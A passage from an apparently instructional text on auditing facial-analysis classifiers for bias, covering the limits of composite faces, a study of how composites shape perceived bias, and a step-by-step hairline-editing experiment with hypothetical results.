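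Unlike a heatmap, which shows only a location, a composite can show a property such as skin tone. But a composite shows which faces a system gets wrong, not why. Owens and colleagues attribute the mistakes to darker skin, but the composites would look the same if the system relied on short hair and the darker-skinned women in the sample more often had short hair. Hair and other features seemed to matter more than skin tone in the studies that changed skin tone directly, although those studies tested different classifiers.

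The composites also average very different numbers of faces. Kairos labelled 164 Black women correctly and 16 as men, and 145 Black men correctly and 6 as women. An average of only six faces still strongly resembles those individuals. To judge a difference in skin tone between composites, an auditor could measure skin tone in every photograph and shuffle the "correct" and "incorrect" labels, as in the permutation test for heatmaps.

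Composites may be most useful for communication. A sample of 223 Black participants saw Kairos's results as composites and as a table of counts, and rated the system as more biased when they saw the composites. The average rating was 3.6 with the composites and 4.1 with the table, on a scale where 1 means very biased. In a mostly white sample of 228, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

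### Testing the forehead pattern

An averaged map can supply the hypothesis for an experiment. Park and He's average for older men was brightest at the upper forehead, while the one for young women was bright across the middle of the face. An auditor could test whether their "attractive" classifier really encodes the forehead unequally as follows:

1. **State the prediction.** For example, raising the hairline by 5% of the height of the face will change the "attractive" logit by a different amount for older men than for young women. The auditor should also say beforehand how small a difference would count as none.
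2. **Choose new faces.** These should be a random sample of each subgroup, including low scorers, and not the 64 top-scoring faces behind each map. Both samples need visible hairlines at similar heights. That excludes women with a fringe and men who are bald, so the auditor should report how many people it removes.
3. **Cover the forehead.** If the logit hardly moves in either group, the bright region was probably misleading. Covering an equal area of cheek shows how much any patch would matter.
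4. **Make the same edit in both groups.** The auditor raises each hairline by the same amount, and also runs each photograph through the editing software without asking for a change, to measure the effect of the software itself.
5. **Check the edits.** People who don't know the hypothesis rate each pair for hairline, age, expression and apparent sex. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the nose and forehead alone could be enough for one classifier to answer "male", so a forehead edit might change more than the forehead.
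6. **Compute Δ**, using one value per person and subtracting the effect of the software.

These are some results the auditor might get, as average changes in the logit:

| | Older men | Young women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the forehead | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Raising the hairline, if the rule is shared | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Raising the hairline, if encoding is unequal | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

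The first row fits either explanation, because older men may simply have more forehead showing. The hairline edit can distinguish the two explanations. With 300 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the effects, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups is about 0.19. A difference of 0.4 would be convincing, but a result of 0 would not rule out a real difference of nearly 0.2. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,100 people per group.

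A Δ of 0 would apply only to hairline height. The classifier could still respond unequally to forehead lines, shine or hair colour, each of which needs its own edit. If Δ is clearly above zero, the auditor can look for the cause by making the older men look younger, or removing their beards, and repeating the hairline edit.

Even then, the forehead might have nothing to do with unequal errors. To find out, the auditor would have to give both groups similar foreheads and see whether the gap in errors shrinks. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) did something close to this for face recognition in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*. They removed every photograph in which hair or a hat partly covered the forehead, and the gap in accuracy between women and men persisted.
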